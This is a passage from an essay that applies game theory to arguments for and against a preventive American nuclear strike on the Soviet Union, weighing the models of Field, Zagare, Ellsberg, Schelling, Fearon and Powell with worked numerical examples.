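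Dalkey ran into a similar problem with a game that was not zero-sum. Each side could aim mainly at the other's weapons or mainly at its cities, and he scored catastrophic damage as infinitely bad. Aiming at cities was then at least as good as aiming at weapons whatever the enemy did, and both countries suffered catastrophic damage. He next let each side divide its forces, and assumed that further damage matters more to a government as total damage approaches a critical level. In his symmetrical example, this produced an equilibrium in which each side aimed 37.5 per cent of its force at the enemy's weapons and neither suffered critical damage. Dalkey warned that his scoring was probably a vast oversimplification of what nations want.

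### Minimax as prudence

Someone who favours the zero-sum view can admit that both countries would lose a nuclear war and still argue that Washington, which could not know Stalin's intentions, should have prepared for the worst he could do. A minimax strategy guarantees a minimum outcome even if the opponent's interests are not really opposed to one's own. Dalkey recalled that the theory appealed to military analysts partly because of this safety, since an enemy's mistake could only help them and they could announce their strategy in advance without losing anything.

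In the table of losses, the worst result of striking is a loss of 5 and the worst result of waiting is a loss of 6. A government that looks only at the worst case should therefore strike, even if it cares only about its own losses and not about its relative position.

But that small improvement in the worst case can come with a much larger expected loss. Let s be the probability that the Soviet Union strikes. The expected loss is 1 + 4s from striking and 6s from waiting, so striking is better only if s is more than a half. If the chance of a Soviet attack is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 1.04 from striking and 0.06 from waiting. The cautious rule still favours a strike because it ignores how likely the worst case is.

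Kenney had much less to lose by being cautious. Searching in the north could lose him at most a day of bombing, and there would be a battle whichever way he searched. In the nuclear case, the supposedly cautious choice starts the war it is meant to guard against.

The worst case also depends on which options the analyst includes. Suppose warning radar, shelters and air defences would reduce the American loss in a surprise attack from 6 to 4. Waiting then has the better worst case, so the same rule recommends it. Wohlstetter's group at RAND applied worst-case reasoning in this way when it looked for safer places to keep the bombers.

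Planning based on capabilities gives even less support to the earliest advice that Blair attributed to von Neumann, which was to attack before the Soviet Union had any atomic weapons. The Soviet Union could not yet launch a nuclear strike on the United States, so the −5 in the zero-sum table did not yet describe a nuclear danger. An adviser who favored attacking at that point had to forecast what the Soviet Union would be able to do years later. To justify starting a war over that future ability, he also had to judge how likely Soviet leaders were to use it, which is the kind of question about intentions that the minimax rule was supposed to avoid.

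## Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and games with retaliation

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a zero-sum game, war can leave both countries worse off than peace, yet each country's best strategy is still to attack. Field and Zagare agree on this but disagree about whether the game describes two nuclear powers, either of which may survive an attack and strike back.

### Field's argument

Zagare sets out the game in a table. Each state waits or attacks without knowing the other's choice. Each cell shows how the two states rank that outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's ranking first.

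| | State B waits | State B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **State A waits** | 3, 3 (peace) | 1, 4 (B wins) |
| **State A attacks** | 4, 1 (A wins) | 2, 2 (war) |

If B waits, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 1 by waiting. Attacking is therefore the dominant strategy for A and, by the same reasoning, for B. War is the only Nash equilibrium, although both states would prefer peace.

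Field holds that two nuclear powers face a prisoner's dilemma if they are self-regarding and each has "some possibility" of destroying the other's weapons or its will to retaliate. They play only once, because a nuclear war leaves no later round in which to reward restraint. According to game theory, each should therefore attack. Neither superpower attacked in four decades, and Field concludes that the theory failed as a forecast. He thinks it also fails as a guide, since a government that followed it would have caused hundreds of millions of deaths.

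The conclusion to attack follows from the payoff table and the assumption about the players, so a critic has to reject one or the other. Field recognizes this and rejects the assumption, while Zagare rejects the table. Field thinks evolution has given most people an inhibition against striking first and an urge to hit back even when they gain nothing by it, and that these feelings helped to keep the peace.

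### No advantage in moving first

Zagare doubts that von Neumann ever had the prisoner's dilemma in mind, and he also argues that nobody could derive a first strike from it. In the table, neither state moves first. If A instead chose first and B saw that choice before making its own, B would attack whatever A did. B would get 4 rather than 3 if A waited, and 2 rather than 1 if A attacked. A would foresee this and attack, to get 2 instead of 1. The result would be the same war as before, so A would gain nothing by going first.

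This counts against the urgency in von Neumann's reported remark, since nothing in the game makes one o'clock better than five, but not against the recommendation to attack, which remains the dominant strategy. Zagare therefore goes too far when he says the policy cannot be derived from the game at all. His better objection is that the game leaves out retaliation. A state that attacks gets the best outcome, 4, only if its victim does not retaliate, and the game includes no move for the victim after the attack.

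### A game with retaliation

Zagare and Marc Kilgour added a chance to retaliate in their generalized mutual deterrence game. Both states first choose between waiting and attacking, as before. If only one attacks, the other then decides whether to retaliate. Retaliation leads to war, and submission gives the attacker victory. The states' rankings of the outcomes stay the same.

A strategy now needs two instructions, one for the opening choice and one for the case in which the other state attacks alone. Because a strategy is a complete plan, "Attack, retaliate" includes a second instruction even though a state that attacks at the start never uses it. That unused instruction matters below. In the table, N marks a Nash equilibrium and S marks one that is also subgame perfect.

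| A's plan (rows), B's plan (columns) | Wait, submit | Wait, retaliate | Attack, submit | Attack, retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait, submit** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **Wait, retaliate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 (N, S) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Attack, submit** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 (N) | 2, 2 (N) |
| **Attack, retaliate** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 (N) | 2, 2 (N, S) |

The game has five Nash equilibria. In one, both states wait and are ready to retaliate, and attacking would lower a state's payoff from 3 to 2. In the other four, both attack, and neither can get more than 2 by changing its plan.

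Three of the war equilibria include an instruction to submit. No state with these preferences would follow it, because submitting has a payoff of 1 and retaliating has a payoff of 2. Subgame perfection excludes these three equilibria because it requires every instruction to be worth following if it ever applied. One war equilibrium and one peace equilibrium remain. Zagare concludes that rational, self-regarding states can deter each other and have good reason to choose the peace equilibrium, since both prefer it.

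He could have gone further. Against an enemy that is certain to retaliate, a government that attacks always gets a payoff of 2. A government that waits, and retaliates if attacked, gets 3 if the enemy also waits and 2 if the enemy attacks. Waiting is never worse than attacking, so a government could choose it without trusting the other side.

That result is implausibly good, and it comes from the scoring, which gives both states a 2 for war, whoever starts it. A country that loses its bombers on the ground and then retaliates with what is left scores as well as the country that surprised it. Yet people who recommended a first strike did so because they thought who struck first mattered a great deal.

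Zagare acknowledges that this version of the game includes no chance of disarming the enemy. He points to another version, in which neither state knows whether the other would or could retaliate effectively. He and Kilgour found three equilibria of that game that are consistent with peace, including one in which peace always holds. Deterrence can therefore work despite some doubt about retaliation. To find out how much doubt is too much, an analyst has to replace the rankings with numbers that measure how bad a war would be.

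### How likely disarmament has to be

Let victory without retaliation be worth 1, peace 0 and mutual nuclear war −10. Suppose the enemy would otherwise wait, and let p be the chance that a surprise attack destroys its ability to reply. The expected payoff from attacking is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

This is more than 0, the value of peace, only if p is greater than 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Field's "some possibility" of disarming the enemy is therefore far too weak a condition. If p is 80 per cent, an attack has an expected payoff of −1.2, so a government that cares only about its own survival and wealth should leave a peaceful enemy alone.

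If the gain from victory is V and the loss from war is L, p must exceed L/(L + V). This threshold is 1/2 when the loss equals the gain, and 100/101 when the loss is a hundred times the gain. Schelling (1960) gives the same test in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He sets war at 0, peace at 1 and victory at h, and finds that an attack with a chance Q of achieving surprise is worthwhile only if Q × h is more than 1. The figures above correspond to h = 1.1.

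So far the enemy has been peaceful. A government that fears an attack has a stronger reason to strike, and Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, worked out how much stronger. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave separate values to striking first and to being struck first, the distinction that is missing from Zagare's table. He then defined a "critical risk", the probability of an enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting:

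critical risk = (peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first)

If being struck first is worth −10, the same as mutual war, the results are:

| Chance of disarming the enemy | Expected payoff from striking first | Critical risk of an enemy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 100% |
| 50% | −4.5 | 45% |
| 80% | −1.2 | 12% |
| 91% (10/11) | 0 | 0% |

With an 80 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, a government that is sure of peace should wait, but one that sees a 15 per cent chance of being attacked should strike first. The enemy can make the same calculation. Ellsberg therefore objected to placing unprotected missiles in Europe. They would do little to deter a Soviet surprise attack, which could easily destroy them, but would make an American first strike more dangerous, and both effects would give Moscow more reason to strike early. Missiles on submarines, which are hard to find,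 raise the enemy's critical risk, the chance of being attacked above which it should strike first. Ellsberg described the framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions" and did not expect it to provide answers.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

If each government fears that the other will attack out of fear, even a small risk might grow until both attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament. In his example, both players do best if both wait. Each then gets 1, compared with 0 if both attack, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack and −0.5 for being its victim.

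He then assumed that each player might attack when it should not, through madness, error or accident, and that both knew the probability. If that probability is 20 per cent and the other player intends to wait, intending to wait is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both still wait. At 80 per cent, intending to wait is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1. Attacking is also better against a player who attacks, so the two countries are now in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both want peace most of all.

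In this model, neither player chooses to attack below a critical probability, 50 per cent in this example, and each knows that the other has no reason to. Above it, both attack at once, so the fears do not build on each other gradually.

The surprise-attack example helps with a disagreement about which game Schelling used to model the superpowers' standoff. Zagare says that Schelling started from chicken. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, says that he assumed both superpowers wanted to coexist but used the prisoner's dilemma as the most accurate model. In the example he started with neither game, and the prisoner's dilemma appears only when the risk of an irrational attack is high. Amadae also writes that no trace of a prisoner's dilemma remained once both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike, which they had by the late 1960s, and had agreed to the SALT I arms treaty.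 That fits the calculation above, because such weapons push the chance of disarming the enemy towards zero.

### The test in 1946, 1950 and 1955

Whether an American attack would have met the test in a given year depends on facts about bombs, airfields and intelligence. Field claims that the case for a first strike hardly depends on the military balance. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is dominant by assumption. But once the calculation includes the chance of disarming the enemy, the case depends almost entirely on the military balance.

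In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to retaliate with, so p was, in a sense, 1. But the figure of −10 stood for a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union could still have hit back with its army. Field notes that the United States lacked the conventional forces to stop an advance into western Europe. If such a war would have meant a loss of 3, the threshold was 3/4. The uncertainty was then whether a handful of American bombs would have made the Soviet government give in before its army moved. Japan's surrender is a poor guide, because Japan was close to defeat before Hiroshima.

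By 1950 the Soviet Union had a few bombs that an attack would have had to find. Suppose it had five, and that an attack had the same independent chance of destroying each. For a 10/11 chance of destroying all five, the attack would have needed a 98 per cent chance against each one. A 90 per cent chance against each would have given only a 59 per cent chance of destroying them all. American intelligence had expected the first Soviet test years later than it happened, and the first photographs from spy satellites came only in 1960, so American planners could hardly have had this kind of confidence.

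However, failure in 1950 would have been less bad than −10, because the Soviet Union had little ability to deliver its bombs to American cities. If the payoff for failure was −2, the threshold was 2/3, and a 92 per cent chance of destroying each bomb would have been enough. But destroying five bombs would not have stopped the Soviet army. The answer for 1950 depends more on the analyst's choice of numbers than the answers for the other two dates do.

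By 1955 both parts of the calculation made an attack harder to justify. The Soviet Union had more bombs, was developing hydrogen bombs and was building aircraft that could reach the United States. If there were a hundred weapons and failure meant a loss of 10, the attack would have needed a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon. This would have been easier if many bombs were stored at one airfield, and harder if a warning allowed some aircraft to take off.

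A 1961 plan for a first strike illustrates how difficult it was to disarm the Soviet Union, even in what Field describes as the most favourable conditions since the late 1940s. Satellites had shown that Soviet forces were small and disorganised, and an intelligence estimate that September put the number of operational Soviet intercontinental missiles at four. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, still estimated that between five and thirteen million Americans might die if the United States struck first. An attack in 1955, without satellites, is unlikely to have had a 91 per cent chance of avoiding retaliation.

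These figures set the value of peace at 0 indefinitely, so they omit the possibility that a later war would be worse because the Soviet Union had grown stronger.

### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers reach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each wants the other to stop but would rather stop than collide. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that mutual attack is the worst outcome and losing is the second worst.

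| | State B waits | State B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **State A waits** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **State A attacks** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Attacking is no longer dominant, because a state that expects an attack does better by giving way. In each of the two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one state attacks and the other gives way.

In chicken, the player who moves first does have an advantage. A driver who is already on the bridge gets across, because the other then has to choose between stopping and crashing. The second driver can announce that she will drive on regardless, but she would not want to carry out the threat. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore for A to attack and B to submit. Zagare, who like Field infers the game from the advice, suggests that if von Neumann had any game in mind, it was probably this one.

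Chicken is also a poor model of a surprise nuclear attack. It fits a dispute over Berlin, where giving way might mean losing half a city, but giving way to a nuclear attack means absorbing the bombs without firing back.

Chicken's mixed strategies also make it an awkward guide. Suppose winning is worth 1, peace 0, losing −2 and war −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each state attacks one time in nine. If war is worth −100 to A instead of −10, B attacks only one time in 99. Zagare, following O'Neill, notes that this is the opposite of what most people would expect. A worse war makes A less willing to attack, so B must attack less often to keep A indifferent between attacking and waiting.

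### Threats that would be irrational to carry out

The threat of retaliation can deter an attack only if the attacker thinks the other side might carry it out. Field asks the reader to imagine the commander of an American submarine after a Soviet attack has destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. He has an order to launch missiles that would kill thirty million people. Deterrence has already failed, firing would not bring back the dead, and there is no future game in which a reputation for toughness would help. Field concludes that a rational commander would not fire, and that a rational enemy, knowing this, would not be deterred.

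Zagare finds a contradiction in Field's argument. Field uses the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma to show that both sides must attack, but those of chicken to show that the victim would not retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim gets 2 by retaliating and 1 by submitting, so a self-regarding victim retaliates. Submission is better only in chicken, where attacking is not a dominant strategy because a state that expects to be attacked should submit.

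Zagare is right about the logic, but Field's commander is still a problem for him. The retaliation game assumes that a victim prefers to strike back, without explaining what the victim would gain. A country may have a selfish reason to destroy enemy bombers that are about to return, or an army that is about to invade, but it is much harder to find one for destroying cities in revenge.

Deterrence does not require certainty, however. With victory at 1 and war at −10, an attack has a negative expected value once the chance of retaliation exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some of the victim's weapons survive, and a 20 per cent chance that somebody then fires them. The chance of retaliation is then 10 per cent, which is just enough to deter. Mutual deterrence therefore requires only that each side have a modest doubt about what the other would do, and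 both doubts can be correct. Field says instead that it requires each side to believe that it alone is rational, which cannot be true of both.

Schelling thought that a rational person could sometimes gain by appearing irrational or by giving up control. He observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. People can also bind themselves in advance, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it to convince the enemy that it will not retreat.

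Zagare accuses Schelling of assuming that leaders are rational when an enemy is deterring them and irrational when they are deterring an enemy. Switching between the two assumptions lets a theorist explain any behaviour, so no evidence could count against the theory. The objection is fair where Schelling relies on an enemy expecting senseless revenge. It is weaker where a government has bound itself beforehand, since it can be rational to commit in advance to retaliation that one would not choose after an attack.

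American planners tried to remove such choices. Field reports that under Eisenhower the plans for Minuteman missiles required launching them in groups of fifty or not at all, each aimed at a single fixed target, and that military planners saw this rigidity as a merit. But a person still had to give the order, and some of Ronald Reagan's advisers felt that he doubted whether he could do it.

Schelling had another answer, which was to threaten an action that creates a risk of war neither side fully controls, such as putting forces on alert or fighting a limited war that might spread. Suppose an aggressor would gain 1 by seizing some territory and lose 10 in a general war. A 10 per cent risk of war makes the seizure worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is just enough to deter it. If the aggressor goes ahead anyway, a defender who would also lose 10 in a war faces an expected loss of 1 from carrying out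 the threat, compared with a certain loss of 10 from starting a war. A rational government might well run that risk even if it would never start the war deliberately.

Zagare's charge of inconsistency does not apply to this argument, but the method is dangerous. Ten separate crises with a 10 per cent risk of war each would carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one war. Surviving one such crisis does not show that the method is safe, and Schelling compared it to surviving a single play of Russian roulette.

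### Rational and self-regarding

Field distinguishes three meanings of "rational". In the broadest, people act to satisfy their desires, whatever these are. A narrower meaning adds that their preferences are stable and consistent and that they use the information they have. The narrowest adds that they are self-regarding. Field adopts this last meaning, which is a legitimate choice of definition.

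But even the narrowest meaning does not produce a prisoner's dilemma. A person who prefers life to death and more goods to fewer need not rank a successful nuclear attack above peace. An attack might remove a threat and increase his country's influence, but it would also destroy possible trade and might fail. If he ranks peace first, attacking is not dominant, and he has a selfish reason to wait if he expects the other side to wait. Field must also assume that victory is better than peace and likely enough to be worth the risk.

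The absence of nuclear war therefore does not show that leaders cared about more than themselves, since purely self-regarding leaders would also have waited if they thought the chance of disarming the enemy was too low. Zagare's explanation has a similar weakness. He concedes that one side or both may never have wanted to attack, so peace does not show that deterrence worked.

Field's other evidence for his view of human nature comes chiefly from laboratory experiments in which many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Zagare considers these experiments irrelevant if the superpowers were playing a different game. The experiments could still be relevant to Field's submarine commander, whose decision depends on whether people will accept a loss to punish someone when they gain nothing from the punishment.

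## Models of when to fight

The calculations for 1946, 1950 and 1955 left out the main point of von Neumann's reported argument, that war with the Soviet Union was coming and would be worse the longer the United States waited. In *MAD with aliens?*, which uses the Cold War to judge whether distant civilisations would attack each other, Korhonen (2013) finds the same reasoning in official studies. In 1954 a Joint Chiefs of Staff study group briefed Eisenhower on a plan to deliberately bring about a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to be a real threat to the United States.

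### War now or war later

Let L0 be the loss from a war now, L1 the loss from a war later, and p the probability of the later war if the United States waits. As in the earlier example of an official who forecasts war like the weather, attacking now is better only if

p × L1 > L0, or p > L0/L1

If a war now would kill 10 million Americans and a war later would kill 50 million, the threshold is 0.2, as in that example. These numbers, like the others in this section, are illustrative.

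The chance of war over ten years depends heavily on the risk in a single year. If that risk is 2 per cent, the chance of ten peaceful years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 0.82, so p is 0.18 and the government should wait. At 5 per cent a year, p is 0.40 and it should attack. An adviser in 1950 probably could not have determined from any evidence whether the yearly risk was 2 per cent or 5.

The answer also depends on whose deaths count. Suppose a war would kill 40 million people across both countries if fought now and 100 million if fought later. The threshold then rises to 0.4, and at 5 per cent a year the two choices are almost tied.

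| Yearly risk of war | Chance of war in ten years | Average American deaths from waiting (attacking now: 10 million) | Average deaths in both countries from waiting (attacking now: 40 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 9.1 million | 18.3 million |
| 5% | 0.40 | 20.1 million | 40.1 million |

An adviser can use expected utility theory to combine these numbers, but the theory doesn't provide them. Estimates of the losses have to come from military analysis and estimates of the yearly risk from political judgement, and whether to count Soviet deaths is a moral choice.

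The remark that war was a question of "when" and not "whether" sets p at 1. Attacking now is then better whenever a later war would be even slightly worse. Korhonen considers the mathematics sound, since any war with a non-zero probability is certain to happen given enough time. That holds if the yearly risk stays the same. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves every year, it never reaches zero, yet the chance that war ever happens is just under 10 per cent. Anyone who called war certain was therefore also predicting that the hostility would not fade. Even at a constant yearly risk of 2 per cent, the chance of war takes about 34 years to reach one half.

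So far this is a decision problem, not a game, because the Soviet Union has no choices in it. Suppose the yearly risk is 2 per cent, but American preparations for an attack frighten Moscow and raise it to 5 per cent. The preparations would then change the American government's better choice from waiting to attacking. To allow for this, an analyst has to give the Soviet Union its own options and payoffs, including the option of offering the United States something in return for peace.

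### Why a bargain might fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments fight at all. War wastes resources that the two sides could have shared, just as two heirs who go to court over a house lose part of the inheritance to lawyers. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning it by force, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 0.4 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

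One reason such a division may fail is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, political scientists have analysed preventive war this way for most of the past two decades. The rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept the guarantee, but both know that the rising state will later prefer to break it.

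Fearon's model has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, which divide something worth 1 in every period:

- w1 is the chance that A wins a war in the first period, and w2 is its higher chance in every later period.
- cB is the cost of a war to B.
- δ (delta) is what a unit received next period is worth now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a unit in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

Fearon assumes that the winner of a war takes everything from then on. He also has to assume how the states bargain. In each period, A takes whatever share it likes, and B can only accept that division or fight.

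From the second period on, A takes so much that B is only just willing to accept. B's prospects are then worth exactly what it could get by fighting, (1 − w2)/(1 − δ) − cB. In the first period A can offer B everything, worth 1, but no more. The best peace that B can hope for is therefore worth

1 + δ × [(1 − w2)/(1 − δ) − cB]

Attacking in the first period is worth

(1 − w1)/(1 − δ) − cB

B prefers war if the second amount is larger, which simplifies to

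δw2 − w1 > cB(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and a war would reduce B's payoff by 2. Attacking now is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to B. The best peace, in which A gives up everything in the first period, is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 3.7, so B attacks. A would promise B 7.5 of the total of 10 to avoid the war, from which A can expect less than 1, but nobody can make A keep that promise once it is stronger.

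B attacks to avoid the bad peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later, and in the model no later war happens. This argument differs from the inevitability calculation, in which a government that expects no later war should always wait. Blair's summary contains elements of both arguments. Von Neumann reportedly thought a clash had to come, but he also saw Soviet power as an obstacle to world government, which it would have remained even if the Soviet Union never attacked anybody.

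Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914. Its leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

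A sufficiently destructive war changes the result. If fighting costs B 9 instead of 2, an attack is worth 0. B does better to take 1 in the first period, even if A then takes everything for ever. (The formula no longer applies here, because A cannot take more than everything.)

### How large the shift in power must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a more general condition. Each side must get at least as much from a peaceful bargain as it could secure by fighting, and what remains after both receive that minimum is the surplus from avoiding war. If the rising state's fighting prospects improve from one period to the next by more than this surplus, the declining state attacks.

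Powell makes two changes to Fearon's model of preventive war. The declining state now makes the offers, so it keeps the savings from peace, and a war permanently destroys a fraction d of what the states are dividing. Let Δ be the rise in A's chance of winning, and suppose both states are so patient that the first period hardly counts. By attacking, B gets an average of (1 − w1)(1 − d) per period. By waiting, it must later give A what A could win by force, which leaves B with 1 − (w1 + Δ)(1 − d). War is better for B if

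Δ(1 − d) > d

| Share that a war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning above which B attacks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 25% | 33 percentage points |
| 40% | 67 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

In this model, a war that destroys half of what is at stake is never worth starting, however fast the rival is growing. That counts against an attack in 1955, when both countries could expect terrible damage, but less clearly against one in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and its position was about to improve a great deal.

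But even in 1946, the model's case for war depends on a lasting victory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account of war does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. An air attack might have wrecked Soviet laboratories, but the country would still have had physicists and uranium. The United States would have had to occupy a vast territory, or bomb it again whenever the work resumed. If an attack had only delayed the Soviet bomb by five years, the United States would then have faced the same decision against a more embittered enemy.

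Powell also describes a reason for war that requires no shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a government may prefer one war to paying indefinitely. Suppose two very patient states together spend 15 per cent of their resources on arms. At least one of them then prefers war if fighting would permanently destroy less than 15 per cent of those resources, even if attacking brings no military advantage. Powell quotes a 1953 letter to John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, in which Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Von Neumann's concern was different, since on Blair's account he doubted that peace would last.

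### Hidden weapons programmes

In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, the rising state grows stronger whatever it decides, as a country might through faster economic growth. But a state gets an atomic bomb only by choosing to build one. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments of this kind. In their model, peace prevails if a rival can see the investment perfectly, because the weaker state knows that building the weapon would bring an attack and so does not build it. If the weaker state can hide the work, it may try to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

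An attack on mere suspicion can be rational. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival is secretly building a bomb, and its spies would find traces of half of all such programmes. They find nothing. In 100 such cases, the rival would have a programme in 40, and the spies would miss 20 of them. They would also find nothing in the 60 cases without a programme, so the chance of a hidden programme is still 20/80, or 25 per cent. If an attack would do Washington 10 units of harm and a finished bomb 50, the threshold for attacking is 10/50, or 20 per cent, so Washington attacks. In three out of four such attacks, the rival was not building a bomb. If the spies could find 80 per cent of programmes, finding nothing would lower the chance to 8/68, about 12 per cent, and Washington would wait.

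Most people in Washington believed that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, but they did not know how close it was to having one. The ultimatum Laurence proposed in 1948 could have worked without a war only if inspectors could check that the Soviet atomic plants had closed. Otherwise Washington could not have known whether the Soviets had complied or were hiding their work.

Openness can also endanger the side being inspected. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians thought they would almost certainly win, and might have compromised if they had known how well prepared the Japanese were. But revealing how they planned to win would have made the Japanese less likely to win. Stalin had a similar problem, since American bombers could have used a list of his atomic plants to choose targets.

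### Fear of a surprise attack

Preventive war is a response to changes over years. Schelling analysed a reciprocal fear that could start a war within hours, in which each side may strike because it expects the other to. Field quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying in 1947 that in atomic warfare offence would be "the only general means of defense". If both governments believe this, each has a reason to strike first.

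In Schelling's own example, fear did not build up gradually between rational players, and Fearon notes that Powell, in a 1989 article, denied that rational adversaries fall into such a spiral. Fearon thinks that if neither side wants to attack unless the other does, they have a coordination problem, which two governments should be able to solve by talking.

Talking helps less if each side would like to attack an unsuspecting enemy. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated encounters do not help, because the loser of the first is dead and cannot retaliate later.

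Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift in power. A government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first, which makes the rival stronger. Suppose the side that attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If a war destroys 10 per cent of what is at stake, each side expects 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from attacking first. No division can give both sides that much, so no peaceful bargain is safe. If a war destroys 25 per cent, each expects only 0.45, and an equal division satisfies both.

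Fearon doubts that leaders often reason in this way. The leaders of 1914 apparently had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until July. He thinks it more plausible that such an advantage makes other disputes harder to settle. By the mid-1950s the danger was realistic, because each country had bombers that the other might destroy on the ground.

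A better argument for expecting war eventually is that governments do not fully control their decisions. Schelling lists faulty information, misunderstanding, misuse of authority, panic and mechanical failure among the ways a country might stumble into a major war. So part of the yearly risk remains even when nobody wants to fight. But governments can reduce that risk, for example by keeping their forces safe enough that a commander who sees a doubtful warning can safely wait.

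### The options between attacking and doing nothing

The inevitability calculation compares attacking with waiting, and assumes a government that waits can do nothing to change the risk or the damage. The table adds some other policies to the case with a 5 per cent yearly risk, but leaves out their financial cost.

| Policy for ten years | Yearly risk of war | American deaths if war comes | Average American deaths |
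|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | War is certain | 10 million | 10 million |
| Wait and change nothing | 5% | 50 million | 20.1 million |
| Contain Soviet expansion | 2% | 50 million | 9.1 million |
| Limit weapons by agreement | 3% | 25 million | 6.6 million |
| Protect the retaliatory forces | 1% | 50 million | 4.8 million |

Attacking is better than doing nothing, but on these figures it is worse than every other policy. Someone who expects the risk to be 3 per cent under containment would put containment's average loss at about 13 million and still prefer an attack. An argument for preventive war has to give a reason to think that policies like containment would fail.

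**Containment** meant resisting Soviet expansion without starting a general war. Field describes the main dispute in Washington as one between people inclined to attack and people who favoured containment or deterrence. But containment could lead to dangerous confrontations over places such as Berlin. Schelling discusses threats that expose both sides to a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week until one gives way. If such a confrontation lasted a year, the chance of disaster would be 41 per cent, about the same as over a decade with a 5 per cent risk each year. Containment was therefore safer than an attack only if such crises were short and rare.

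**Arms control** can reduce the shift in power that makes a declining state want to fight. Fearon points out that a rising state may benefit from limiting its own strength, since this may prevent an attack. He compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too.

Cutting the number of weapons can make a surprise attack easier, though. Schelling warned that on some questions, such as a limit on missiles, concern about surprise attack could reverse the usual case for disarmament. Suppose each country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both have 200, one country can fire one missile at each of the other's and leave only about 100. If both have 800, it would have to fire three at each, or 2,400 in all, to leave about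 100. A limit of 800 is therefore safer than a limit of 200. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) that measures against surprise attack were compatible with a national military policy and might eventually win the support of the armed forces.

Protected forces require no agreement with the enemy and, as in the game with retaliation, leave the enemy little to gain by striking first. If war comes anyway, they do not make it less terrible, and by the 1960s they would have helped to make it much worse.

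Changes within the Soviet Union might have reduced the risk without an American attack. Stalin was over seventy in 1950 and died in 1953. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containment, expected Soviet power to break up or mellow if the West kept it from expanding. A government that waits can find out whether this is happening and still attack later, though with a greater loss. Suppose the loss from attacking rises evenly from 10 to 50 over ten years, so that it is 14 after one year. Waiting a year is better if there is more than a 29 per cent chance that the danger will have passed by then, because 0.71 × 14 is less than 10.

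A government that waits to learn more may get bad news. Powell describes how Britain, unsure what Hitler wanted, made him larger and larger concessions in the 1930s. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Germany had grown stronger in the meantime. Hitler had his own calculation of when to fight, and had told his commanders in 1937 that German strength would peak, relative to its enemies, between 1943 and 1945. To someone who had watched these years closely, as von Neumann had, waiting to learn more could look like a proven mistake.

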